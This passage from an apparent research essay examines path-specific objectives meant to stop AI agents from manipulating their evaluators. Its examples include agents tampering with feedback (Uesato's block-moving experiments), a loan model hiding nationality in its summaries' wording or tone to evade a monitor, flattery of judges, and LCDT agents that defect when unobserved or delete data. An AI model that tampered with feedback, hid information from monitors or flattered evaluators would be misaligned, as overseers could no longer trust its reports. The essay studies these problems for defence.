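A closely related problem arises in research on prediction, where a model is called performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that people generate in response to it. Olah and Taylor's condition has the same form if we treat the agent's distribution over actions as the model and the evaluator's reaction as the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. No single model is stable, and with repeated retraining the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. An agent that kept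 switching to the best reply to its latest behaviour would also alternate forever in Armstrong's copying game.

Even where a stable model exists, it may not perform best after people have reacted to it. It may also be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that computing a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. For agents that act over many steps, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that even a random mixture of policies can be unstable, because the policy also changes how the environment moves between states.

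A further difficulty arises if the agent can revise itself. Suppose that on Monday it gives its evaluator a 30% chance of being lenient, and that by Wednesday it will have evidence about which standards the evaluator has actually adopted. On Monday the agent treats the imagined standards as an independent draw from its current estimate, so nothing it sees by Wednesday would be evidence about them. It therefore sees the Wednesday update as a mistake, and would prefer to rewrite itself to keep the 30% estimate whatever it observes.

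A commenter raised this worry about Armstrong's version, but tying the default to real behaviour doesn't clearly remove it. Taylor looked for a rule that would stop the agent from making more paperclips after someone pressed the button, but found none that was reflectively stable, meaning one an agent would have no reason to replace.

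## The view that someone must be able to carry out the intervention

Choosing a default sets the imagined evaluator's standards, but it doesn't explain how a careful reader could read a flattering report and still keep those standards. Pearl thinks this needs no explanation, because the score equation already covers the case. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser disagree in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020). They hold that a counterfactual is well defined only relative to an intervention, so a causal question has a definite meaning only if some manipulation would answer it.

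The most direct manipulation for obtaining the careful reader's 4 would use the same reader twice. We would give them the plain report and record their standards, return them to the state they were in before reading it, and then give them the flattering report while holding their standards at the recorded level. Robins and colleagues point out that such a cross-over trial is usually impossible. People can't unread a report, and nobody knows how to hold a person's standards in place. Robins and colleagues instead propose an experiment that changes the treatment rather than the person.

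### Taking a cigarette apart

Their example starts from a randomized trial in which some smokers quit. Smoking (A) causes heart attacks (Y), partly by causing hypertension (M). Nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale in a year, and the researchers want to use the trial to forecast how many heart attacks there would be if all smokers switched to them, compared with if all smokers quit.

Pearl's method would calculate Y(a=1, M(a=0)), the outcome for a smoker whose blood pressure is what it would have been without smoking. Robins and colleagues instead split smoking into nicotine (N) and everything else in the cigarette (O). Ordinary smokers get both and non-smokers get neither. Anyone could give a smoker a nicotine-free cigarette, which delivers O without N.

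The two quantities are equal under two conditions:

- Nicotine affects heart attacks only by way of hypertension.
- The other components have no effect on hypertension.

In that case,

$$Y(n{=}0,\,o{=}1)=Y(o{=}1,\,M(n{=}0))=Y(a{=}1,\,M(a{=}0))$$

The first step holds because the outcome depends only on the other components and on hypertension, and hypertension depends only on nicotine. The second step holds because someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes has the same blood pressure they would have if they didn't smoke. Once we hold their hypertension fixed, whether the smoke contained nicotine makes no difference to their heart.

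Both approaches use the same formula to estimate the average outcome from the trial:

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}[Y\mid A{=}1,M{=}m]\;p(m\mid A{=}0)$$

The formula takes the heart attack rates among smokers with and without hypertension and weights them by how common hypertension is among people who quit. Pearl's approach justifies the formula with cross-world independence, an assumption that no experiment can test. The split makes the forecast testable, because once the new cigarettes are on sale, someone can run a trial of them to check the forecast.

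If a condition fails, the two quantities differ. Suppose tar also raises blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would then have more hypertension than non-smokers, so a trial of those cigarettes would not measure Pearl's quantity. It would still measure the effect of switching to them, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

The same construction can help with other treatments that always occur together. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses it to separate the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia.

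### A copy without the praise

The flattering report also has two parts, praise and findings, and it contains fewer findings than the plain report because the praise takes up space. An editor could delete the praise and give the rest to a careful reader, who would then see only those findings, without being flattered.

A reader of the edited report gives it the imagined score if the praise affects the score only through the reader's leniency and the thin findings don't affect the reader's standards. An actual person then gives the edited report a 4. On the manipulability view, this gives the entry of 4 a definite meaning, because it predicts the score readers would give that report.

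The second condition could fail if thin findings make readers suspicious. They might then mark everything more harshly and give the copy a 3. The imagined evaluator would not do this, because they apply the standards they would have had after reading the plain report.

The first condition fails if noticing the flattery is part of judging the report. A strict careful reader gives the flattering report two points less than the plain one, but the example never settled what the deduction was for. The mark for the edited copy depends on the answer:

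| What the strict reader deducts points for | Mark for the copy without praise | Plain report's lead over the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing findings (2 points) | 4 | 2 |
| Missing findings (1 point) and praise (1 point) | 5 | 1 |
| Praise (2 points) | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, flattery doesn't change the agent's reward, because the editor removes the praise before anyone marks the report. The agent therefore never learns that readers dislike the praise. Under the standard formula for ideal training, equal rewards leave the starting probabilities unchanged, so an agent that flattered half the time before training would still do so afterwards.

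Designers could attach a note saying that the original contained three compliments to the reader. This splits the praise again, into the information that the author flattered the reader and the pleasure of being flattered. If the note's only effect is that the reader makes the usual deduction, the mark is 4 again. But the note might also make the reader stricter than a plain report would, so the new split needs a new condition.

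Some flattery can't be separated from the content. If a user asks whether they were right to walk out on a friend, "you were right" is both the compliment and the answer. The chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattered people in much this way, by affirming what they had done. If we delete the affirmation, there is no answer left to score. On this view, asking how an unflattered reader would have scored the reply has no clear meaning unless someone can describe another intervention that would settle it.

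### A looser test

In an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) counts an intervention as well defined if, for each person, the supposed event, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail a single outcome or a single probability distribution over outcomes. He does not require that anyone be able to carry out the intervention.

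One of his examples is a genetic variant that nobody can yet alter. It passes the test because we can easily suppose that the variant is different and everything else is the same. He contrasts this with supposing that a town's temperature is 30 degrees instead of 40. The wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might also have to be different. This could happen in several ways, which might have very different effects.

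Manipulations that people can carry out often pass this test, but not always. VanderWeele notes that "the patient takes pill A" doesn't specify whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening, which may matter. Deleting the praise from a report is similarly ambiguous, because an editor could leave the report shorter or fill the space with neutral text, and readers might mark the two versions differently.

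The careful reader who stays strict is more like the town than the gene. The reader might be distracted, or might have been warned that the author is a flatterer. A distracted reader gives the flattering report a 7, as in the earlier example, and we can suppose that a forewarned one gives it a 3. Saying only that a careful reader saw the flattery and stayed strict therefore doesn't determine a mark. VanderWeele's remedy is to specify the situation further, for instance by adding that the reader paid ordinary attention and had no warning. But if we rule out every cause that could have kept the reader strict, it is unclear how the laws of nature could allow the situation.

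However, the designers may not need a unique mark. VanderWeele notes that an intervention can be less ambiguous for a coarser outcome, such as whether someone's blood pressure is above or below 130. Here, the designers mainly need to know whether the flattering report gets a higher mark than the plain report, which got 6. The original mark of 4 and the forewarned reader's 3 are both lower, and only the distracted reader's 7 is higher. VanderWeele also discusses treating an ambiguous intervention as a weighted average of its versions. If half the readers were distracted and half were forewarned, the average would be 5.

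VanderWeele holds that whether anyone can carry out an intervention has more to do with its usefulness for policy than with whether the causal question is well defined. I think he is right about the meaning of the question. But designers need a way to obtain training scores, so they still have a practical reason to look for an intervention they can carry out.

### Changing what passes along an arrow

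A causal diagram suggests another kind of intervention, which leaves the report as it is and changes only the input to one of the later equations. Díaz (2023) develops this idea in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*. He draws a random value from the distribution of the cause among people with the same background characteristics and sends it along the chosen arrows. The actual value of the cause and the form of the equations don't change.

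He compares this to audit studies of discrimination, in which researchers change what a decision-maker is told about a person without changing the person. In one, neonatologists read about a woman in imminent labour and said how likely they were to recommend intensive care. The researchers randomly varied her race and socioeconomic status in the description. In another, researchers randomized the names on job applicants' résumés.

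Díaz does not require his interventions to be feasible. He calls them "non-agency" interventions, meaning they describe how causes work without recommending an action. He prefers to call Robins and colleagues' position the agency view, and objects to the name "interventionist" because every counterfactual account of causation involves interventions.

In the report example, we could send the plain report along the arrow to the reader's standards and the flattering report along the arrow to the score. The flattering report would then score exactly 4, the imagined score. If we instead sent along the first arrow a report drawn at random from an agent that flatters half the time, the flattering report would score 6.5, as it did when the default was an even mixture.

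Audit studies show only that someone can intervene on an arrow between a document and its reader. Researchers can change the name on a résumé before a recruiter sees it, but they can't make one name affect the recruiter's prejudices and another affect the rest of the recruiter's judgement. The arrows from the report to the standards and to the score both pass through one person's single reading, so nobody can change one arrow without changing the other.

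According to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, such an experiment requires a physical interface through which one mechanism receives its information about the cause, so that someone can change that input while other mechanisms receive the original. The experiment also can't run the same mechanism twice on one individual with conflicting inputs.

An evaluation split between two people could meet these requirements. One person would read a report and write a marking scheme, and the other would use the scheme to mark the report. We could give the plain report to the first person and the flattering one to the second. The mark would measure the nested counterfactual if flattery could cause leniency only through the marking scheme. If the flattering report also made the second person more lenient, some of the influence would remain.

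### Feedback on an action that was not taken

In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and gets feedback on another, so the action being evaluated has not affected the evaluator. Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D environment where the agent collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could tamper with it by pushing or throwing a block. The evaluator was a neural network that did not account for tampering. Using two learning algorithms, they compared decoupled agents with agents that received approval for the action they had just taken.

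| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of own action (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of own action (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning from true rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

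Most of the improvement came from using approval and optimizing only one step ahead, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The better of the two decoupled agents matched the rate in the last row, which suggests how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has no reason to. By contrast, an agent penalized whenever a detector flagged possible tampering learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

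Decoupling works here because the agent corrupts the feedback by throwing a block, not by asking about throwing one. Flattery, however, can influence the evaluator just by being read. If the agent submits a plain report but asks the evaluator about a flattering one, the evaluator has to read the flattering report to mark it, becomes lenient, and gives it a 9.

The method assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. In particular, it fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the feedback for queries about those same actions. The researchers suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely chose such actions, but they leave this to future work.

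They also describe an idealized version in which the agent sends a supervisor a text description of each action before taking it. A description such as "two findings and three compliments" might inform the supervisor without flattering them. But it would leave out much of what they need to judge a report, such as whether the findings are any good.

### Approval before the effect sets in

An evaluator can also be unaffected because of the order of events. Suppose flattery takes time to work, so a careful reader marks the first flattering report strictly and becomes lenient only afterwards. Then an actual reader gives that report a 4.

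This doesn't remove the incentive to flatter for an agent that submits two reports to the same reader and maximizes the total. Two plain reports earn 6 + 6 = 12, but two flattering reports earn 4 + 9 = 13. The agent accepts a lower mark on the first report because its flattery makes the reader more lenient on the second.

MONA removes this incentive because the agent's reward for the first report is only that report's mark plus the overseer's forecast of its usefulness. If the forecast is no better for the flattering report, the agent writes plainly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not any later states or rewards. Because the agent still has an incentive to control the current approval, MONA doesn't help when flattery works immediately.

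In one of their experiments, a language model made loan decisions in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the wording of its summaries. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The same change made little difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

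MONA lost this advantage when the approval depended on what happened next. The researchers replaced the rater's forecast with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision. The agent then learned to influence that copy by conveying nationality through the tone of its summary. Similarly, if the approval for the first report included the second report's actual mark, flattery would again earn 13 instead of 12.

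The overseer therefore has to give approval without seeing the consequences, even though these might show whether the work was any good. Farquhar and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed nearly the opposite remedy for sycophancy, showing overseers a simulation of how the advice turns out. That could expose a pleasing but bad answer, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes brings back the incentive for multi-step manipulation. They would rather use foresight and address sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

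### Running an AI judge again

The cross-over trial is much easier if the evaluator is a language model, because we can restart a model and leave the conversation out, whereas we can't return a person to the state they were in before it. If we also keep the weights and random seed the same, the two runs share the same background conditions. Leaving the conversation blank is like freezing the evaluator at the start, while replacing it with a plain conversation is like using a trusted policy as the default.

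Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, made this comparison with six AI judges. A language model answered a question, saw what six named people supposedly thought, and answered again. Each judge then rated the same final answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing those people's views and once with them. The researchers compare the first condition to clinical trials in which the people who assess patients don't know which treatment each received.

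Seeing the other views made the discussion's effect on answer quality look larger to some judges and smaller to others, so hiding the discussion doesn't just remove a bonus that every judge would have given. Hiding it removes only the discussion's direct effect on the judge. If the other people persuaded the model to give a wrong answer, the judge still sees that answer, as it should.

If an agent compliments the judge in an earlier conversation and then submits a plain report, a fresh copy of the judge can mark the report without having seen the compliments. But the fresh copy will read any compliments in the report itself.

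A partial deletion can also leave an indirect influence. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a 2026 study of how models use their earlier replies, reran its evaluation with a judge that saw only the user's earlier messages. This hides anything the model said to impress the judge, but if the model flattered the user, the user may write differently afterwards, and the judge still reads those messages. To prevent this kind of influence, Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective cuts indirect paths as well as direct ones.

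A judge that was not influenced by an AI's actions may still assess them poorly. Guerra and colleagues' judges gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 97.5% of answers known to be correct when they could see the correct answer, but to only 73.3% when they could not. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that information explaining the user's request consistently helped AI judges assess safety on one set of novel prompts, but made no significant difference on a multilingual set. Irrelevant context barely affected most of the judges, so removing it would have helped little in those tests.

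Hiding too much from the judge can also harm the system that learns from it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what judges saw on seven benchmarks. On instruction following and question answering, a system's answers got worse when it revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see material the answers had to respect. On instruction following, the loss grew with each round of revision and persisted when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints on the answer.

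Kumar and colleagues also found that about a tenth of the source material accounted for almost all of its effect. Designers might therefore be able to give a fresh judge only a small part of the context without losing much accuracy. But they would have to choose passages that inform the judge without influencing its standards, which is the same problem as separating a report's content from its praise.

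## The view that the imagined world is incoherent

Even if designers can't find an intervention that would keep an evaluator strict, they can write strict standards into the agent's planning model, the edited world model the agent uses to choose its action before taking it in the real world. On the third view, this edit can go wrong in a more basic way, because the planning model may describe a world that contradicts itself. The agent would then choose its reports by the scores they get in an impossible situation.

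The fullest argument about this took place in 2021, in an online discussion of the decision rule LCDT.

### An agent that assumes it can't affect anyone's decisions

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger wanted to stop advanced AI systems from deceiving people, but had no good definition of deception. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021), they propose a broader restriction that would cover it. LCDT stands for "Lonely CDT", and CDT is causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. The lonely version works as follows:

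1. Start with a causal diagram in which labels mark every decision that an agent makes. People count as agents, and so does the system's own future self.
2. Find each path from the present decision to another agent's decision, and cut the last arrow on it.
3. Replace the missing input with a fixed prior, which is a guess about what the system will do.
4. Choose the action that does best in the edited diagram, and take that action in the real world.

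If p is the prior and D is someone else's decision, the system predicts D by averaging over its own possible actions a′:

$$P_{\text{cut}}(D=d)=\sum_{a'}p(a')\,P(D=d\mid do(a'))$$

The answer is the same whichever action the system is considering. The system makes the cuts only when choosing an action, so at other times it can keep and improve an accurate model of its influence on people.

In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent can cooperate or defect without knowing whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its action, or in use, where nobody does. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while defecting in use earns 4. An ordinary agent has some reason to cooperate now so that it might defect later. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect the overseer, so it sees nothing to gain by cooperating and always defects, even when the overseer can catch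 it.

This rule cuts too much for our purposes. Suppose, as before, that every evaluator is careful and really gives a plain report 6 and a flattering one 9. If the evaluator's mark counts as a decision and the prior is even, an LCDT agent expects 7.5 for either report, so it has no reason to flatter, but no reason to write well either. Shimi and Hubinger accept that such an agent is indifferent between its options and couldn't even ask a person to open a door. They would mainly use LCDT for systems that imitate or simulate others.

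A path-specific objective avoids this problem by cutting the arrow to the evaluator's standards and keeping the arrow to the score. But it still combines the effects of one action with a human response to a different action, which is what critics of LCDT objected to.

### The kite that is gone and still flying

In the discussion, Joe Collman asked what an LCDT agent should expect when its action changes what someone else can do. In his example, a kite's owner is flying it, and the agent can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The owner can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. If the agent burns the kite and the owner's decision can't depend on that, there is still a two-thirds chance that the owner will move a kite that no longer exists.

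Shimi replied that the agent uses its prior over its own action to predict the owner's options as well as the owner's choice. Collman worked out that if the prior gives burning the kite a 10% chance, the agent must predict a 90% chance that the owner has all three options and a 10% chance that the owner has only the angry one. The agent must keep these probabilities even after deciding to burn the kite.

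Collman saw only two possibilities. The agent could conclude that burning the kite does nothing, or it could hold inconsistent beliefs, such as being 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that its owner is still flying it. Those probabilities imply at least a 79% chance that the owner is flying a kite that is gone. Since no one can do that, consistent beliefs would put the second probability at 1% or less.

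He thought the problem would be almost universal, since nearly anything an agent does will eventually change some other agent's options. An agent that consistently believed it had no influence on other agents would therefore have to believe it had no influence on anything.

Collman objected to only some cuts. We can coherently suppose that the owner ignores the fire when choosing what to do, because that only makes the owner strange. But supposing that the owner still has options that the fire removed contradicts the rest of the model.

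An evaluator who carefully reads an agent's compliments and stays strict is unusual, but the rest of the model doesn't rule out that reaction by definition. Suppose instead that the agent deletes the raw data behind its report. By default, it would have kept the data, and the evaluator would have checked the figures against them. If the objective holds the checking at its default value, the imagined evaluator has checked the figures against data that no longer exist.

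### Where the contradiction is

Shimi denied that the cut model is incoherent. The agent first uses everything it knows to draw the causal diagram, then cuts the arrows, and then decides using only what is left. The cut model no longer contains the information that would show that the cuts are false, so the agent can't use it to derive a contradiction.

Steven Byrnes compared this to a standard puzzle in decision theory, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. An LCDT agent might likewise treat the owner's lack of a kite as correlated with its decision but not caused by it. Byrnes still thought the model was incoherent, because an agent clever enough to build it would notice the missing arrow. Hubinger answered that the agent should know the arrow exists but ignore it when deciding.

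Koen Holtman, who had designed agents that plan in deliberately altered models, objected to the word "contradiction" because it suggests that the model might crash, whereas a causal model always returns a score for any action. He pictured the owner in the kite example miming flying a kite, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. He called this weird but not incoherent.

Collman later agreed that these models are coherent in their own terms. He used "incoherent" to mean that there is no clear way to translate such a model back into a probability distribution over real worlds, because different parts of it assign different probabilities to the same thing, such as the kite's existence.

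*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) helps to explain why both sides could be right. It adds rules to a causal model specifying which combinations of values are possible. In one example, the model includes the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C or above. The temperature is 35°C, which is 95°F. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 and leave the Celsius equation alone, the model has no solution, because the equation still gives 35°C and 104°F is 40°C. Anything we say about the result is then vacuously true, including that the patient gets heatstroke and that the patient does not. We get a useful answer only if we also disconnect the Celsius variable from its equation, so that it can change to 40.

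Holtman's statement holds for ordinary causal models, which have no such rules. The kite model returns a score unless someone adds the rule that flying a kite requires a kite. With that rule, no state of the world contains both the ashes and the flying.

Holtman's mime also satisfies the rule, but only because Holtman has changed the description of what the owner does from "flying a kite", which requires a kite, to "moving your arms as if flying a kite", which doesn't. So whether a cut is coherent depends on which variable the designers hold at its default value.

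### What an incoherent model can cost

A model may always return a score, but the score may be useless. Holtman described this as garbage in, garbage out, and worried that an edited model might feed its equations inputs far outside their training data. But he also thought the right kind of garbage could be useful, since it might remove a dangerous incentive while leaving the agent fairly good at its job.

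Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence. It arises only when the agent makes a decision, and because the agent learns separately, its knowledge of the world isn't affected. He asked what bad things such an agent would actually do.

Collman suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space. The agent assumes that its future self will produce the same output whatever it does now, so deletion seems to have no downside. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm that passes through other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere.

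This could happen with an evaluator in the case of the deleted data. Suppose the evaluator gives a report 6 after checking it against the data and 3 if it can't check, and the agent earns an extra half point for saving storage space.

| | Keep the data | Delete the data |
|---|---|---|
| What really happens | 6 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Checking held at its default value | 6 | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 |

The agent deletes the data because its imagined evaluator can check them anyway.

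Hubinger answered the self-deletion worry by saying that LCDT is supposed to produce an agent that never deceives, not one that is already safe in every other way. An agent that would delete itself in use would also do so in training, where its designers could see and correct this. Collman accepted that the agent wouldn't deceive anyone, but doubted that designers could find a version that behaved well, since almost any goal would lead it to harm others for small gains.

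Hubinger proposed making the agent's goal to imitate HCH, an idealized arrangement in which simulated people answer questions by consulting other simulated people. HCH wouldn't delete itself, so an agent imitating it wouldn't either. But Collman pointed out that a good simulation of people would probably contain components that count as agents. The system would then ignore part of its own influence on the simulation and misjudge how to improve it. Hubinger agreed this was a real concern.

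A cut can also miss the influence that matters. In another of Collman's examples, an agent swaps the wiring of two buttons before a person presses one. This changes what the button does but not which one the person presses. An agent could similarly leave an evaluator's standards alone and alter the form so that a 4 is recorded as a 9. Shimi thought that an LCDT agent would reveal the swapped wiring to any overseer. Collman expected only that it wouldn't put effort into hiding the swap, so designers could often catch this kind of interference in training. But correcting the cases they noticed would still leave the ones they missed.

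### Drawing the same facts differently

Collman also argued that the agent's conclusions depend on how someone happens to draw the diagram. In the kite example, the kite exists exactly when the agent hasn't burned it, and also exactly when its owner is able to fly it. Either fact could supply the equation for the kite's existence:

```
Diagram 1:   burning --> kite exists --> owner can fly it

Diagram 2:   burning --> owner can fly it --> kite exists
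```

Both diagrams give the right answer before the last arrow into the owner's part is cut, but they give different answers afterward. With a 10% prior on burning, an agent that burns the kite is certain in the first diagram that the kite is gone, but in the second it is 90% sure that the kite still exists.

A defender of causal models can reply that the second diagram is wrong, because the owner's ability to fly the kite does not bring the kite into existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* makes a similar point about the equation that links the tides to the moon's gravitational force. We could rearrange it to calculate the force from the tides, but this wouldn't make the tides a cause of the force. The person drawing the diagram has to get the direction of the arrows right, because that direction is a fact about the world.

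This reply doesn't work as well for Collman's other example, the agent that deletes itself. One diagram has an arrow straight from deletion to free memory. Another adds a step in between, the amount of memory that the agent's future self takes up. Neither has an arrow pointing the wrong way. But if the extra step counts as part of an agent, LCDT cuts the arrow into it, and deletion no longer seems to free any memory.

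The evaluator's score raises the same difficulty. If every evaluator is careful, a plain report always goes with strict standards and a mark of 6, and a flattering report always goes with lenient standards and a mark of 9. At least three score equations fit these facts, but they disagree about a flattering report once the standards stay strict:

| What the score equation uses | Flattering report, strict standards |
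|---|---|
| The standards only | 6 |
| The report only | 9 |
| Both, as in our example | 4 |

An agent that used the first equation would be indifferent between the reports, one that used the second would flatter, and one that used the third would write plainly. If a strict reader of the flattering report is possible, the correct equation is the one that gives this reader's mark. Otherwise, it is hard to say what would make any of the three correct.

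Collman suggested drawing the diagram in a way that would prevent the kite contradiction. The owner's future options come immediately after the agent's action and are treated as part of the owner, and everything else is derived from them. Because the cut leaves the options unchanged, the agent also concludes that the kite survives. The model is then consistent, but the agent thinks that burning the kite would fail, and would think much the same about most of its other actions.

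### When two things can't vary separately

Philosophers of causation have a general condition for this kind of problem. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, says that a cause and its effect must be "distinct in the right way". His test, independent fixability, requires that interventions could set the variables to any combination of their values. He counts a combination as possible unless logic, the meanings of the terms or the laws of causation rule it out.

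The positions of a wheel and one of its spokes fail the test, because turning the wheel moves the spoke as part of the same event. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and the behaviour of its ion channels pass, because researchers can change either one separately, even though the channels are parts of the membrane. So a whole and its part can pass the test, as long as the variables that describe them can vary separately.

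Total cholesterol and its components fail the test too. Beckers and colleagues point out that nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180, since the two add up to 190. Even a possible change may be ambiguous. Raising the total to 200 could mean raising LDL, which promotes plaque in the arteries, or HDL, which helps to clear it, so we can't tell how the change would affect the patient.

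If two things can't vary separately, it may be a mistake to ask what effect one has with the other held fixed. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that a well-known argument about the mind makes this mistake. According to that argument, a brain state already produces our behaviour, so the mental state that depends on it plays no part in causing it. Testing this directly would mean changing the mental state while keeping the underlying brain state the same, which is impossible.

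Philosophers have a similar dispute about experiments on mechanisms. Baumgartner and Casini argue that researchers can't manipulate a whole and its part in the way some philosophers require, because the two can't change independently. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that scientists perform such manipulations all the time, and that a part also has causal relations with the other parts of the same whole. This matters for an evaluator because reading has parts that affect one another. If someone removed a reader's pleasure in the compliments, the reader might also pay less attention, which might affect the mark.

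### Can an impossible supposition tell us anything?

If the imagined evaluator is impossible, then on the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, their scores couldn't rank anything. On that account, every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, because there is no possible case in which it could fail. It would be true that the evaluator gives the flattering report a 4, and also true that they give it a 9.

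People do seem to draw only some of the consequences of an impossible supposition, as when a mathematician asks what would follow if a false conjecture were true. But this needs a rule about which consequences to draw. *On Functional Decision Theory* raises this problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, in which an agent supposes that its own decision procedure gives a different output. They treat this as a mathematical falsehood and don't explain how to work out what would happen if it were true. The critique suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses the other option, which is possible.

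Pruss (2026), in *Action-guiding counterfactuals*, shows how much a counterfactual depends on what we hold fixed. Alice knows everything about human affairs and is by nature unable to lie. Someone asks her whether there is poverty. She reasons that, since she is always right and truthful, there would be no poverty if she said there was none. So she says there is none, in order to abolish poverty.

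Pruss wants to block this by holding fixed the facts that Alice can't influence, including the existence of poverty. But her knowledge and honesty are also facts she can't influence, and together these facts rule out her saying that there is no poverty. He considers a ranking in which facts about Alice's character are given up first, but finds it rather ad hoc. The ranking also doesn't help if someone asks Alice whether she can lie, because all the relevant facts are then about her character.

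A causal model does provide a ranking, because the equation that the designers cut gives way and the others stay. We can therefore get a definite mark from a reader who is flattered but stays strict. But the fact that flying a kite requires a kite is not an equation that the designers can cut and still be talking about flying a kite. To get an answer in that case, they have to replace the impossible supposition with a possible one.

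### What an evaluator must keep in order to have seen the report

An imagined evaluator who sees the report can't be free of all its effects, since seeing it is one of them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues more broadly that our ordinary idea of an unmanipulated person relies on a will that has no causes outside itself, which nobody has. Even plain, true information can change what people want, so we can't separate good advice from manipulation just by asking whether someone's goals changed.

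We can at least ask which of the report's effects on an evaluator are part of having read it and which only follow from reading it.

| Effect of the report | Could it be absent in someone who has read and understood the report? |
|---|---|
| Knowing that the report contains compliments | No, because this is part of knowing what it says |
| Noticing that findings are missing | Yes, but the evaluator would have less basis for a mark |
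| Enjoying the compliments | Yes, since some people would feel nothing |
| Becoming lenient | Yes, if leniency is more than a belief about the report |
| Learning from the report that a statistical method is unreliable | No, because this is part of understanding the argument |
| Marking later uses of that method more harshly | Yes, but the evaluator would be ignoring something they know |

The last two rows correspond to Collman's distinction. An evaluator who has learned that a method is unreliable but keeps giving it full marks is possible, though strange and probably bad at the job. It is impossible, however, for an evaluator to have understood the argument without learning its content. If the designers define the evaluator's standards to include beliefs about which methods work, then holding those standards at their default would require this impossible evaluator.

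In Holtman's own designs, the imagined world is physically the same as the real one, except that the agent's computer runs different software. This could occur, so there is no contradiction. But if the imagined software writes a plain report, the imagined evaluator reads that report and has no basis for judging the flattering one. Holtman also notes that LCDT cuts the last link in the chain leading to a human decision, whereas counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering systems scored as if nobody had read their answers, cut the first. Cutting the first link keeps the imagined world consistent because nobody in it has read the answers.

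### A test for a coherent cut

Independent fixability requires every combination of values to be possible, which is stricter than an objective needs. The designers need to check only the combinations that the objective uses. If the plain report is the default, for example, they don't need to check whether a lenient reader of a plain report could exist.

Let $Z_{\bar a}$ be the value of the cut variable under the default action, and let $S_{a,Z_{\bar a}}$ be the values that everything else takes in the edited model when the agent takes action a. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of combinations that are possible, in the sense that Beckers and colleagues use. The cut is coherent if, for every available action a and all background conditions ε that could arise,

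$$\left(S_{a,Z_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon),\; Z_{\bar a}(\varepsilon)\right)\in\mathcal C$$

The designers would first write down what the evaluator must know for the report to count as seen, and what each variable requires by definition. Then, for each action the agent could take, they would check whether anything it creates or destroys conflicts with the default values. For LCDT, they would have to check every response possible under the prior.

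The deleted-data example fails this test, since nobody can check figures against data that don't exist. But the designers could hold the evaluator's *willingness* to check at its default, instead of the checking itself. A willing evaluator who finds the data gone can't check the figures and gives the report a 3. Deleting the data then scores 3.5 in the edited model, as it does in reality, so the agent keeps the data. With the same change, the kite's owner still wants to fly a kite but is no longer flying a missing one.

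Passing the test doesn't guarantee a unique score. The distracted reader and the forewarned reader are both possible, but only the forewarned reader gives the flattering report a lower score than the plain one.

The result also depends on what counts as possible. A careful reader who sees the flattery and stays strict passes the test if that combination only has to be consistent with the definitions. Woodward's condition also requires it to be causally possible. In our example, flattery makes every careful reader lenient, so this reader fails Woodward's condition unless something else about them or their circumstances was different beforehand.

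## The view that the past must be changed to explain the missing influence

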